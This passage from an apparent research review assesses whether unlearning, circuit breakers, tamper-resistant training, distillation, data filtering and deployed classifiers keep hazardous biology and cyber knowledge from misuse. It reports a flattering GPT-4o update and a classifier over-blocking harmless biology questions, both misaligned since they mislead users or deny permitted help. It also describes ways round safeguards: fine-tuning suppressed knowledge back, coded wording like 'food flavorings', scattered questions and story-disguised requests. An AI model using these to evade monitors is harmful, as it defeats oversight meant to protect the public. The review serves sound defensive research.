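Le and colleagues applied their method to a circuit-broken model that another team had released. Measured by which answer letter the model favored, the method recovered 89 percent of the hidden ability. But when the model wrote freely, its text scored only 0.45 for coherence, against about 1.0 with the password. Counting only coherent answers, the recovery was 35 percent. A disruption that makes a paragraph incoherent may leave an answer letter unchanged, because the letter is only a single token.

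Łucki and colleagues report something similar for RMU. The prefixes that restored the most correct answers didn't necessarily stop the model from writing gibberish. Other prefixes restored normal conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident, which could be worse than no answer for a novice who can't check them.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined what two RMU-type models wrote after direction removal had changed their answers. Only 40 to 47 percent of the samples contained reasoning that supported the right choice. In others, the explanation contradicted the choice or didn't support it. The samples were small, and even answers that had been right all along came with sound reasoning only about 60 percent of the time, so some of the problem existed before the attack.

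A recovered WMDP score of 60 percent therefore overstates how helpful the model would be to an attacker. Still, circuit breakers do not protect written answers against tampering. Che and colleagues also attacked eight versions of Llama trained to refuse harmful requests, including the released RR model, and scored their written replies. All eight were vulnerable to tampering. An attacker who has restored a model's recall could also keep training it until it writes fluently. None of these experiments measured uplift, so it is unknown how much a tampered model would help someone build a weapon.

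### Reapplying the safeguard after a customer's training

Li and colleagues designed RMU for a model that never leaves the provider's servers. If a customer fine-tunes the model, even on harmful data, the provider applies RMU afterwards. The provider is therefore the last to train the model, unlike in the experiments above, where the attacker trained it last.

This is a fair reply to the fine-tuning results, but it gives up part of Li and colleagues' original claim. They wrote that unlearned models would be safer even after a jailbreak because they would lack the hazardous knowledge. The weights evidently still contain most of that knowledge, so the protection works only if the customer cannot train the model after the trigger is in place. It is lost if the provider skips the step once or a thief copies the files.

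The method also has to work on models that an adversary has helped to train. A customer might teach a model to discuss pathogens under code names, which a trigger trained on ordinary research papers could fail to recognize. Testing for this requires attackers who choose the training data knowing that RMU will be applied afterward. Reapplying RMU could also spoil a model that a vaccine company had trained for its own research. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users, such as virology researchers, access to the unrestricted model instead.

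### Training against tampering

Developers can't stop others from retraining a model once its weights are published, so some researchers try to make safeguards that survive retraining. TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. RepNoise adds noise to the activations that carry harmful information, which is meant to keep an attacker from recovering it.

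TAR was the only method that resisted most of the fine-tuning attacks in the experiments by Che and colleagues, where only one of nine attacks raised the model's score by more than ten points. But the model trained with TAR scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation and could barely write fluently, so few people would want to use it. Deeb and Roger point out that TAR's developers had already found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights.

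According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. That is a large improvement on 16 steps, but still a small amount of training for anyone with the hardware to run the model.

The field also lacks agreed tests. *TamperBench* (2026), which evaluates 21 open-weight models under nine tampering attacks, describes a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation, because studies differ in their attacks, measures and assumptions about the attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for tests that cover the full range of tampering methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of these defenses as a key evidence gap. The new results from Xiao and colleagues are encouraging,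 but for now developers can't rely on tamper-resistant training to protect published weights.

### Distilling a suppressed model into a fresh one

Suppression leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights, so a more promising approach moves the model's useful abilities to new weights. In *distillation*, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses a suppressed model as the teacher and a student that starts with random weights and none of the knowledge. The teacher's output on hazardous text contains little of the hazardous knowledge, so the student has little of it to copy.

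Their first experiment shows why the student has to start from random weights. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second model on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. By its behavior, the bilingual model met the retraining standard for forgetting Korean. Yet when they fine-tuned it on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model did. A student that started from random weights and was trained to match the same output relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

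So even a perfect imitation of ignorance can leave the knowledge in the weights, and no test through prompts could tell the difference.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with models suppressed by RMU and two other methods. Distillation made all of them harder to retrain, and some came close to a model that had never seen the unwanted material. In a second experiment, on forgetting multiplication and division, RMU produced a poor teacher because it damaged the model's addition and subtraction and did not fully suppress the unwanted arithmetic. A student can learn whatever its teacher still reveals, so if a trigger missed some hazardous texts, the teacher would pass on part of that knowledge.

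Training a student from scratch is expensive. To reduce the cost, the researchers damage the suppressed model's weights instead of discarding them, then use distillation to repair it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model remains. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value before the noise is added. Damaging the model more makes it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it takes longer. At the strongest setting, the result matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent as much computation. The method also required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every text.

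Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. On WMDP, with the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity. But it lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost five points, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training.

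Distillation is the only one of the three replies that turns suppression into something close to removal. Companies already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and running unlearning first would add little to their costs. A developer that wasn't already planning to distill would pay much of the cost of training a new model, and might do better to filter the training data from the start.

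## What comparison with models that never learned the material shows

Most of the experiments so far compared a protected model with the same model before protection was added. To find out whether interruption prevents misuse as well as deletion would, researchers need a model that never learned the hazardous material but is otherwise the same. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models from scratch and compared them with circuit-broken ones.

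### Training with and without the biology papers

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture richer in science. The training runs differed only in their data. One model was trained on all the text, and the others only on text that passed a filter.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model pick out technical terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The final list had 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". The *strong filter* discards every document that contains at least two of them, which removed about 8 percent of the web pages, or some 35 million documents. The *weak filter* does the same for web pages, but in the final mixture it passes flagged documents to a small classifier and restores those classified as harmless.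 On a labeled test set, the list flagged 98 percent of the documents it should have, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

The filtered models serve as the retrained models in the retraining standard, and the text that the filter removed serves as the forget set. The match is close but not exact, because their training used a little of the remaining text twice to reach 550 billion tokens.

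The researchers then applied circuit breakers, in the form of RR, to unfiltered and filtered models. A second version added *latent adversarial training* (LAT), which trains a model to resist giving unwanted answers when its activations are disturbed to provoke them.

### Scores without tampering

WMDP's biology questions often give away their answers. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, and three language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also made a second test that never shows the model the options. For each option $a$ to a question $q$, they calculated

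$$s(a) = \frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{|a|}$$

where $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer and $|a|$ is the answer's length. The option with the highest $s(a)$ counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length keeps long answers from losing just because they contain more words.

The *Deep Ignorance Model Suite* from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that took part in the study, lists the exact scores as percentages. Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

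| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 29.5 | 29.1 | 54.1 |
| Circuit breakers + LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 56.4 |
| Weak filter + circuit breakers | 25.5 | 26.8 | 56.5 |
| Strong filter + circuit breakers | 25.0 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
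| Strong filter + circuit breakers + LAT | 27.8 | 24.0 | 56.6 |

With the options hidden, filtering beats plain circuit breakers, but adding LAT closes the gap. With the options shown, circuit breakers do better.

Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests alone doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores. When the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 100,000 multiple-choice examples, both gained only about two points in biology.

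A circuit-broken model therefore scores lower on the ordinary test than a model that never learned the material. The filtered models may have picked up some facts from documents the filter missed, or they may use general biology to rule out unlikely options. A trigger that fires on the subject stops that kind of reasoning too. This difference is a failure under the retraining standard, but it may be an advantage for preventing misuse.

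Attacks through the prompt also gave mixed results. Circuit breakers held up better when the prompt included 16 solved examples. Filtering held up better on average against a prefix that an automated search had optimized to bring out correct answers. These experiments give little reason to prefer removing the knowledge over interrupting its use when an attacker has only a chat window. But neither attack was designed specifically to defeat circuit breakers, and the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues had defeated them completely.

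### Retraining on biology and on Wikipedia

The two approaches give different results when someone has access to the model's weights and can train it further. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, reports that circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's score after a little of this training. The filtered models improved too, but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one.

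The filtered models learned from the attack, but slowly, and EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. Casper described the result more strongly in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

WMDP's questions come from the same body of research as these papers, so the circuit-broken models may have learned some answers from the attack, the problem Feng and colleagues warned about. A second experiment used Wikipedia articles instead. The filtered models' biology scores did not improve, but the circuit-broken models' protection quickly failed, so the circuit-broken models must have recovered knowledge they already had.

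Given the Wikipedia result, a company with no bad intentions could also disable the safeguard without noticing, by fine-tuning a downloaded circuit-broken model on its own documents.

Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards, but that fine-tuning used 305 million tokens, only about 0.06 percent of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one such attack at about $50 in computing time. They say this is enough to reverse the safeguard, but that slightly overstates the result, since the filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one afterwards.

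O'Brien and colleagues expect that finding good training text will be the harder part for an attacker. They note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle here, because an attacker doesn't need to write test questions, and this forget set consists of published papers. Text about actual weapons would be harder to collect. The researchers say it is not well understood how the effort spent collecting such text relates to an attack's success.

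### When the prompt contains the answer

An attacker can give a model trained on filtered data the missing information without changing its weights, either by pasting the information into the prompt or by having the model look it up with a search tool.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in the forget set. In the "closed-book" version, the model saw only the question. In the "open-book" version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

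The filtered models scored close to chance when answering from memory, and almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtered models that also had circuit breakers did poorly even with the abstract. The reported results don't include circuit breakers on an unfiltered model, but filtering alone had not stopped the models from using the abstract, so the circuit breakers must explain the difference.

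Hazardous material can trigger an interruption whether it comes from the model's weights or from the prompt, whereas deletion only removes material from the weights.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already argued that even perfect deletion would leave this gap. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after deletion and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material. They argue that an attacker can find a prompt for which

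$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

so that the second model, with help from the prompt, behaves as if it had never forgotten anything.

They illustrate this with a developer who wants a model that can't reason about tigers. The model has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer perfectly deletes the concept of a tiger, but has to leave "big" and "striped" because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again.

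Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. Their definition of filtering includes filters within the model, so it could cover interruption. They also see problems with forbidding a subject, because the developer has to foresee the harmful uses and an attacker can learn from a refusal which recipes are dangerous. An attacker could learn the same thing from sudden gibberish.

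The open-book experiment supports this argument in the simplest case, where the prompt contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues did not test a harder case that Shumailov and colleagues raise, in which a user describes a weapon by its properties and the model works out the rest from ordinary chemistry.

### How much a model that can read adds

If an attacker already has the right paper, the model may not help them much. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about search tools, since a person who can connect a model to a search tool could also use the tool directly. On this view, the open-book result shows a gap in filtering, but one that gives attackers little extra help.

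The test's design partly supports them. They wanted questions that a nonexpert could easily answer after reading the abstract, so a model that answers correctly has done something its user could have done alone. However, they also asked Claude for challenging, PhD-level questions that required background knowledge, so some may have been harder than intended.

The counterpoint is weaker when the reading is difficult. A novice with fifty papers might not know which ones matter, or why two report different results. A model that could sort this out would provide uplift even if it had learned none of the material in training. Answering a four-choice question from a single abstract doesn't measure that ability, and better models are likely to have more of it.

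For a hosted model, the ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on filtered data and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get useful answers from a model that doesn't know the subject when anyone else uses it.

### Filtering and circuit breaking together

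Because the two methods fail in different ways, O'Brien and colleagues combined them. The combined models scored close to chance on both biology tests, but so did the unfiltered model with circuit breakers and LAT. The benefit of combining appeared under attack, where adding circuit breakers to filtered models made them more resistant to solved examples in the prompt and to attacks that alter activations, with similar results on the other tests. Activation attacks were surprisingly effective against filtering alone when the answer options were visible. The combination gave the best overall protection in the study.

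Combining data filtering with interruption failed against an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. No version resisted this attack. Fine-tuning probably disables the mechanism that interrupts harmful processing, leaving a filtered model that can still use information supplied in the prompt.

Combining filtered training data with a trigger that interrupts harmful processing therefore works best for a model on a company's own servers, where users can't retrain it. The trigger can stop the model from using hazardous text in a prompt, and if an attacker gets past it, the model still has little hazardous knowledge of its own. In a model whose weights are published, most of the lasting protection comes from filtering.

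### How far the results extend

These models are weak, since the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50 percent on the full WMDP biology test. On the version without the 405 easy questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scored 64.6 percent. With the answer options hidden, the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing, which leaves little room to measure how much knowledge a method removes or an attack restores.

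The models also have no training in following instructions and often repeat themselves, so testing them can't establish whether an attacker would get usable text. Even their recall scores are hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology texts to the training data to try to make filtered models harder to retrain, but scores on the biology tests often rose. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

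Filtering may also work only for harms that depend on precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than the unfiltered one, and it was more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of compliance. Circuit breakers protected both models fairly well. A model doesn't need specialist knowledge to write a threatening message, so there may be no set of documents whose removal would prevent it.

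Later experiments suggest that filtering has more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, either by discarding whole documents or by hiding only the medical words and phrases within them. At the largest size, the model trained with words and phrases hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The model trained with whole documents discarded matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Filtering was also ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

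Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in their training data. The larger the model, the more filtering reduced its ability to predict viral proteins, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. In the largest model, filtering greatly reduced the accuracy of predictions about mutations in retroviruses but barely changed it for the family that includes influenza.

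Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every size. Larger models took more computation, but the largest, with 3 billion parameters, needed only 12 to 20 hours on one high-end GPU, at a cost of $47 to $79. The protein sequences are in public databases, whereas O'Brien and colleagues hope the equivalent text for their models will be hard to collect.

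## What deployed systems show

Companies that sell access to the most capable models have to decide whether interruption is reliable enough. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, Claude Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor, such as one developing a biological weapon. Anthropic still sells the model to the public and relies on separate detectors to stop it from giving that help. Google and OpenAI run similar systems. In each case the model keeps its dangerous abilities and the company interrupts their use, but most of the mechanism runs on the company's servers, outside the model's weights.

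### Monitoring Claude's answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used two language models in addition to Claude. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked Claude's answer as it appeared. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what Claude may and may not help with. The system led to about 19 more refusals in 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

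Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put that system's extra computation at 23 percent and describe two ways attackers got past it. One was to scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and ask Claude to reassemble it. The other was to have Claude answer in coded language, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question.

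Attacks like these also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent on a test of hard science questions when asked normally, but 32.3 and 49.0 percent under two such attacks. Someone who gets past the safeguard may therefore get worse instructions. But the difference between the two scores suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

The newer system evaluates each answer together with its question. A linear probe uses Claude's activations to score each token as Claude writes. If the score gets too high, a second language model also scores the exchange, and the system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores is above a threshold.

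Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to decide partway through. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to nerve gas. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50 percent chance of harm on the shared opening, though the opening contains nothing harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each token $t$ by

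$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. If the averaged scores at three points are −4, −4 and 3, and $\tau$ is 1, the third point gets 99.8 percent of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation brings a large one.

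In December 2025 the researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it act on the results. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of queries to the second model, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent. It used 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous generation. If that generation still added 23 percent to the cost of running Claude, the new one adds less than 1 percent.

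Comparing the refusal rate only with the original 0.38 percent overstates the improvement. In the researchers' comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, and two intermediate designs refused less than 0.04 percent.

Anthropic paid testers to search for universal jailbreaks, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent about 1,736 hours testing the new system and made about 198,000 attempts. One attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but none did so for all eight.

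The previous generation had 13 failures of the first kind in 695,000 attempts, and the new system had one in 198,000. At the previous rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and if attempts were independent, there would be one or none about 12 percent of the time. The new system is probably harder to break, but one failure is too few to tell by how much.

A failed search by paid testers is also weak evidence that no jailbreak exists. Against one of the intermediate designs, testers in the same program found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the program found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

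### Reading the prompt before Gemini answers

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe research that informed the probes Google has deployed on its Gemini models to detect misuse. They studied requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe reads activations from a middle layer while the model processes the prompt, so the system can act before an answer begins, but the probe doesn't monitor the answer.

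The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 90 tokens makes up one ten-thousandth of that average, so it barely affects it. The probe the researchers selected averages the scores over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. The table shows the error rates, in percent, of both probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to do the same job.

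| Type of prompt | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
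| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

Running the selected probe takes less than one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run the language model. When the system sent the 8 percent of prompts with the least certain probe outputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Multi-turn conversations and disguised requests are the weak points, as they were for circuit breakers. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

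When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged prompts are harmless. If 100 prompts in a million were attacks, the selected probe would catch 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose the probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. That is sensible for a company with many customers, but it lets more attacks through in return for fewer interruptions.

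### Pausing GPT-6 Astra and replacing Fable

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that can stop an answer partway through. Classifiers read the model's activations as it writes. If they detect that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The answer then either ends or resumes.

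OpenAI uses this pause for higher-risk cases. Fast classifiers check all conversations for content about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They pass what they find to a second model, which is trained to apply OpenAI's rules and can block the response. OpenAI's description of these monitors doesn't include how much computation they use.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the protected model, Astra, on harmless requests and on requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests in the second group, compared with 66.2 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked more of the harmless requests, 4.7 percent compared with 1 percent. About one in six of the requests that should have been refused, in SecureBio's view, still got a substantive answer. SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that such answers vary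 in how risky they are, so this figure doesn't measure how often Astra gave dangerous help.

OpenAI is less worried about a single response getting through because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. The value of delay in Clymer and colleagues' safety case rests on the same assumption. That assumption fits a novice trying to grow a known pathogen, the threat that OpenAI's current safeguards mainly address. But OpenAI is also preparing for models that could help an expert create a new pathogen, and delay protects less well against someone who needs only one or two answers.

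According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026, have identical weights. Fable is for the public, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Comparing them gives an unusually clear view of how much an external stop can do. In one test, Mythos wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts.

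When a user asks Fable for something related to cybersecurity, a probe on the model's activations flags the request, and a second model decides whether to block it. On most interfaces, blocked requests then go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The safeguards fired so consistently during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that Fable performed almost exactly as Opus 4.8 would have.

So two products with the same knowledge in their weights can give customers very different results, as defenders of interruption claim. However, these tests used only undisguised requests. Anthropic describes its safeguards as extremely difficult but "not impossible" to jailbreak for people who try to hide what they want.

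Consistently blocking harmful requests can also block harmless ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about lab results and symptoms. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no figure for how many the classifier misses.

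### A stop outside the weights

Like circuit breakers, these systems respond to patterns in a model's activations, so an attacker may get past either kind of defense by finding a wording that produces unfamiliar activations. Cunningham and colleagues list circuit breakers among related methods that use a model's internals, but their own system, unlike circuit breakers, doesn't change Claude's weights.

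Keeping the stopping mechanism separate from the model makes it easier to change. Anthropic could retrain its biology classifier without changing Fable 5, whereas changing a trigger in the weights produces a new model, and the company would have to retest its other abilities. When OpenAI found new jailbreaks for Astra through its own searches, it added protections against them. Outsiders can't easily track such changes. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test of how often the classifier blocks harmless academic questions, warns that its results apply only to the time of testing, because Anthropic may retune the classifier at any time.

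A company that uses a separate mechanism to interrupt harmful processing can also apply different rules to different customers. It can serve a vaccine developer and an anonymous user with the same model, whereas a company that had deleted the relevant knowledge would need a second model for the vaccine developer. The mechanism can also record which accounts trigger it. OpenAI, for example, reviews accounts that its monitors flag repeatedly and can restrict or ban them.

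But a company can fail to switch on a stop that is separate from the model. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on chats with the company's contractors from then until April 2026. According to a commentary on the company's disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. A trigger trained into the weights would have been active in those chats because it is part of the model. This is a good reason to have both a trained trigger and a separate stop, even on a company's own servers.

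### Misuse that nobody detects

Three large companies rely on interruption, which is evidence that they consider it acceptable for people with prompt access. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, and they also have commercial reasons to prefer a safeguard that lets them sell the same model to biologists.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that unnamed actors had attempted to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO, a US radio station. Such a report can include only the attempts that Anthropic detected. If another user got past both the classifiers and the later reviews, their activity would look like ordinary use in the company's records.

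The absence of a known disaster doesn't prove that safeguards work, because disasters would be rare even without them. If unprotected models led to one biological attack every ten years on average, the chance of seeing no attack in two years would be about 82 percent even if the safeguards did nothing.

Red-team tests are better evidence than the deployment record, but they can also miss attacks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), another language model produces the labels used to judge whether a probe was right, and the evaluation excludes any text that model did not label. If the probe and the labeling model both fail to recognize a kind of attack, the test won't count it as a miss. The paper lists biological weapons as future work that needs its own training data and tests, so a good result on cyberattacks can't be assumed to carry over.

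### If someone steals the weights

An external stop works only on copies of a model that run behind it. Someone who stole the files of Fable 5.1 would have the same weights as Mythos 5.1, without the probe, the second model or an account that Anthropic could close. The model would still have its refusal training, but fine-tuning can remove that.

The companies treat theft of model weights as part of the misuse problem. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced safeguards against misuse together with security measures to prevent such theft. OpenAI encrypts Astra's files, limits what can leave its networks and watches for attempts to copy the weights out.

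A trigger in the weights would still be present in a stolen copy, but anyone able to steal and run a leading model could probably remove it by fine-tuning. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data would leave the thief with more work to do, but it would also withhold that knowledge from the vetted biologists whom Anthropic and OpenAI want to serve.

The argument that interruption is enough for a hosted model therefore also assumes that the model stays hosted. No test of a classifier can support that assumption, which depends on network security, the honesty of employees and how badly a well-funded government wants the model's files. A developer could have an almost unbreakable classifier and still face most of its risk from theft.

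### What open-weight developers report

Developers who publish their weights can't rely on a separate classifier, because users can choose not to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have also already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove safeguards built into the weights.

A responsible developer would test what its model could do after tampering before releasing it. Yet the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no such tests. In the paper's survey, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model found to have published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. This may not hold for models released since the survey.

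The timing of tests matters for open-weight models because a developer can't act on the results once people have downloaded the weights. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

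Testing a model this way measures the danger but doesn't reduce it. If the results are bad, the developer can hold the model back, or try to build one that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments make data filtering the most promising safeguard for published weights, but developers disclose little about whether and how they use it. Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI says it filtered Astra's training data, partly to reduce personal information. In these descriptions, neither company says whether it removed hazardous biology.

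*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites work in which data filtering proved ineffective for the open-weight model gpt-oss, in contrast to O'Brien and colleagues' results. Filtering might work less well in a more capable model, or this particular filter might have let too much through. Outsiders have trouble telling which explanation is right because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed and how much computing it used for filtering.

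## Whether calling interruption "unlearning" misleads

When developers disclose little about a safeguard, outsiders depend on the words used to describe it. "Unlearning" suggests that a model has lost knowledge, but Li and colleagues used the word for RMU, which leaves most of the hazardous knowledge in the weights.

Whether the name misleads is a separate question from whether the method works. RMU may work on a company's servers, where users can only send text, while its name misleads a developer who plans to publish the weights. The name is a problem only if it leads people to rely on the method where it fails.

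Deeb and Roger note that earlier research used "unlearning" both for removing information and for making it harder to access. Feng and colleagues include a "heuristic" kind of unlearning, which aims to make a model refuse to produce the unwanted content. RMU counts as unlearning by that definition, but so does ordinary refusal training on the same subject. Bogen and colleagues think methods for suppressing output arguably have nothing to do with unlearning, and compare them to alignment techniques, which steer a model's behavior.

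### Passing a test without forgetting

Researchers usually support a claim of unlearning by asking the model questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 papers from that year and found that 82 percent compared answers about material the model should forget with answers about material it should keep. They also observe that most unlearning papers don't state what kind of attacker their results should hold against.

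To show how little such a test can require, they wrote a simple filter for TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. If a question or answer contains the name of a forgotten author, the filter replaces the answer with a refusal. It blocked at least 99.7 percent of the answers about forgotten authors and none of the others, without changing the model's weights.

They similarly trained a classifier to recognize hazardous questions using half of the WMDP test questions, then tried it on the other half. The resulting system scored 31.7 percent in biology, compared with 31.2 percent for RMU. It did worse than RMU on cybersecurity, and it had the advantage of training on questions very like those in the test. Still, a system that deletes nothing can match RMU's biology score, so that score doesn't prove that RMU made the model forget.

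Asking the model more questions would not solve the problem. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions. For example, until Lee and colleagues retrained their bilingual model, it looked like one that had never learned Korean.

Automated scores can miss an answer that is still in the output. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), researchers trained a model to forget an invented author, then asked it which language she wrote in. The score for overlap with the correct answer had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20, but the response still contained the key word "English".

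### A formal test for obfuscation

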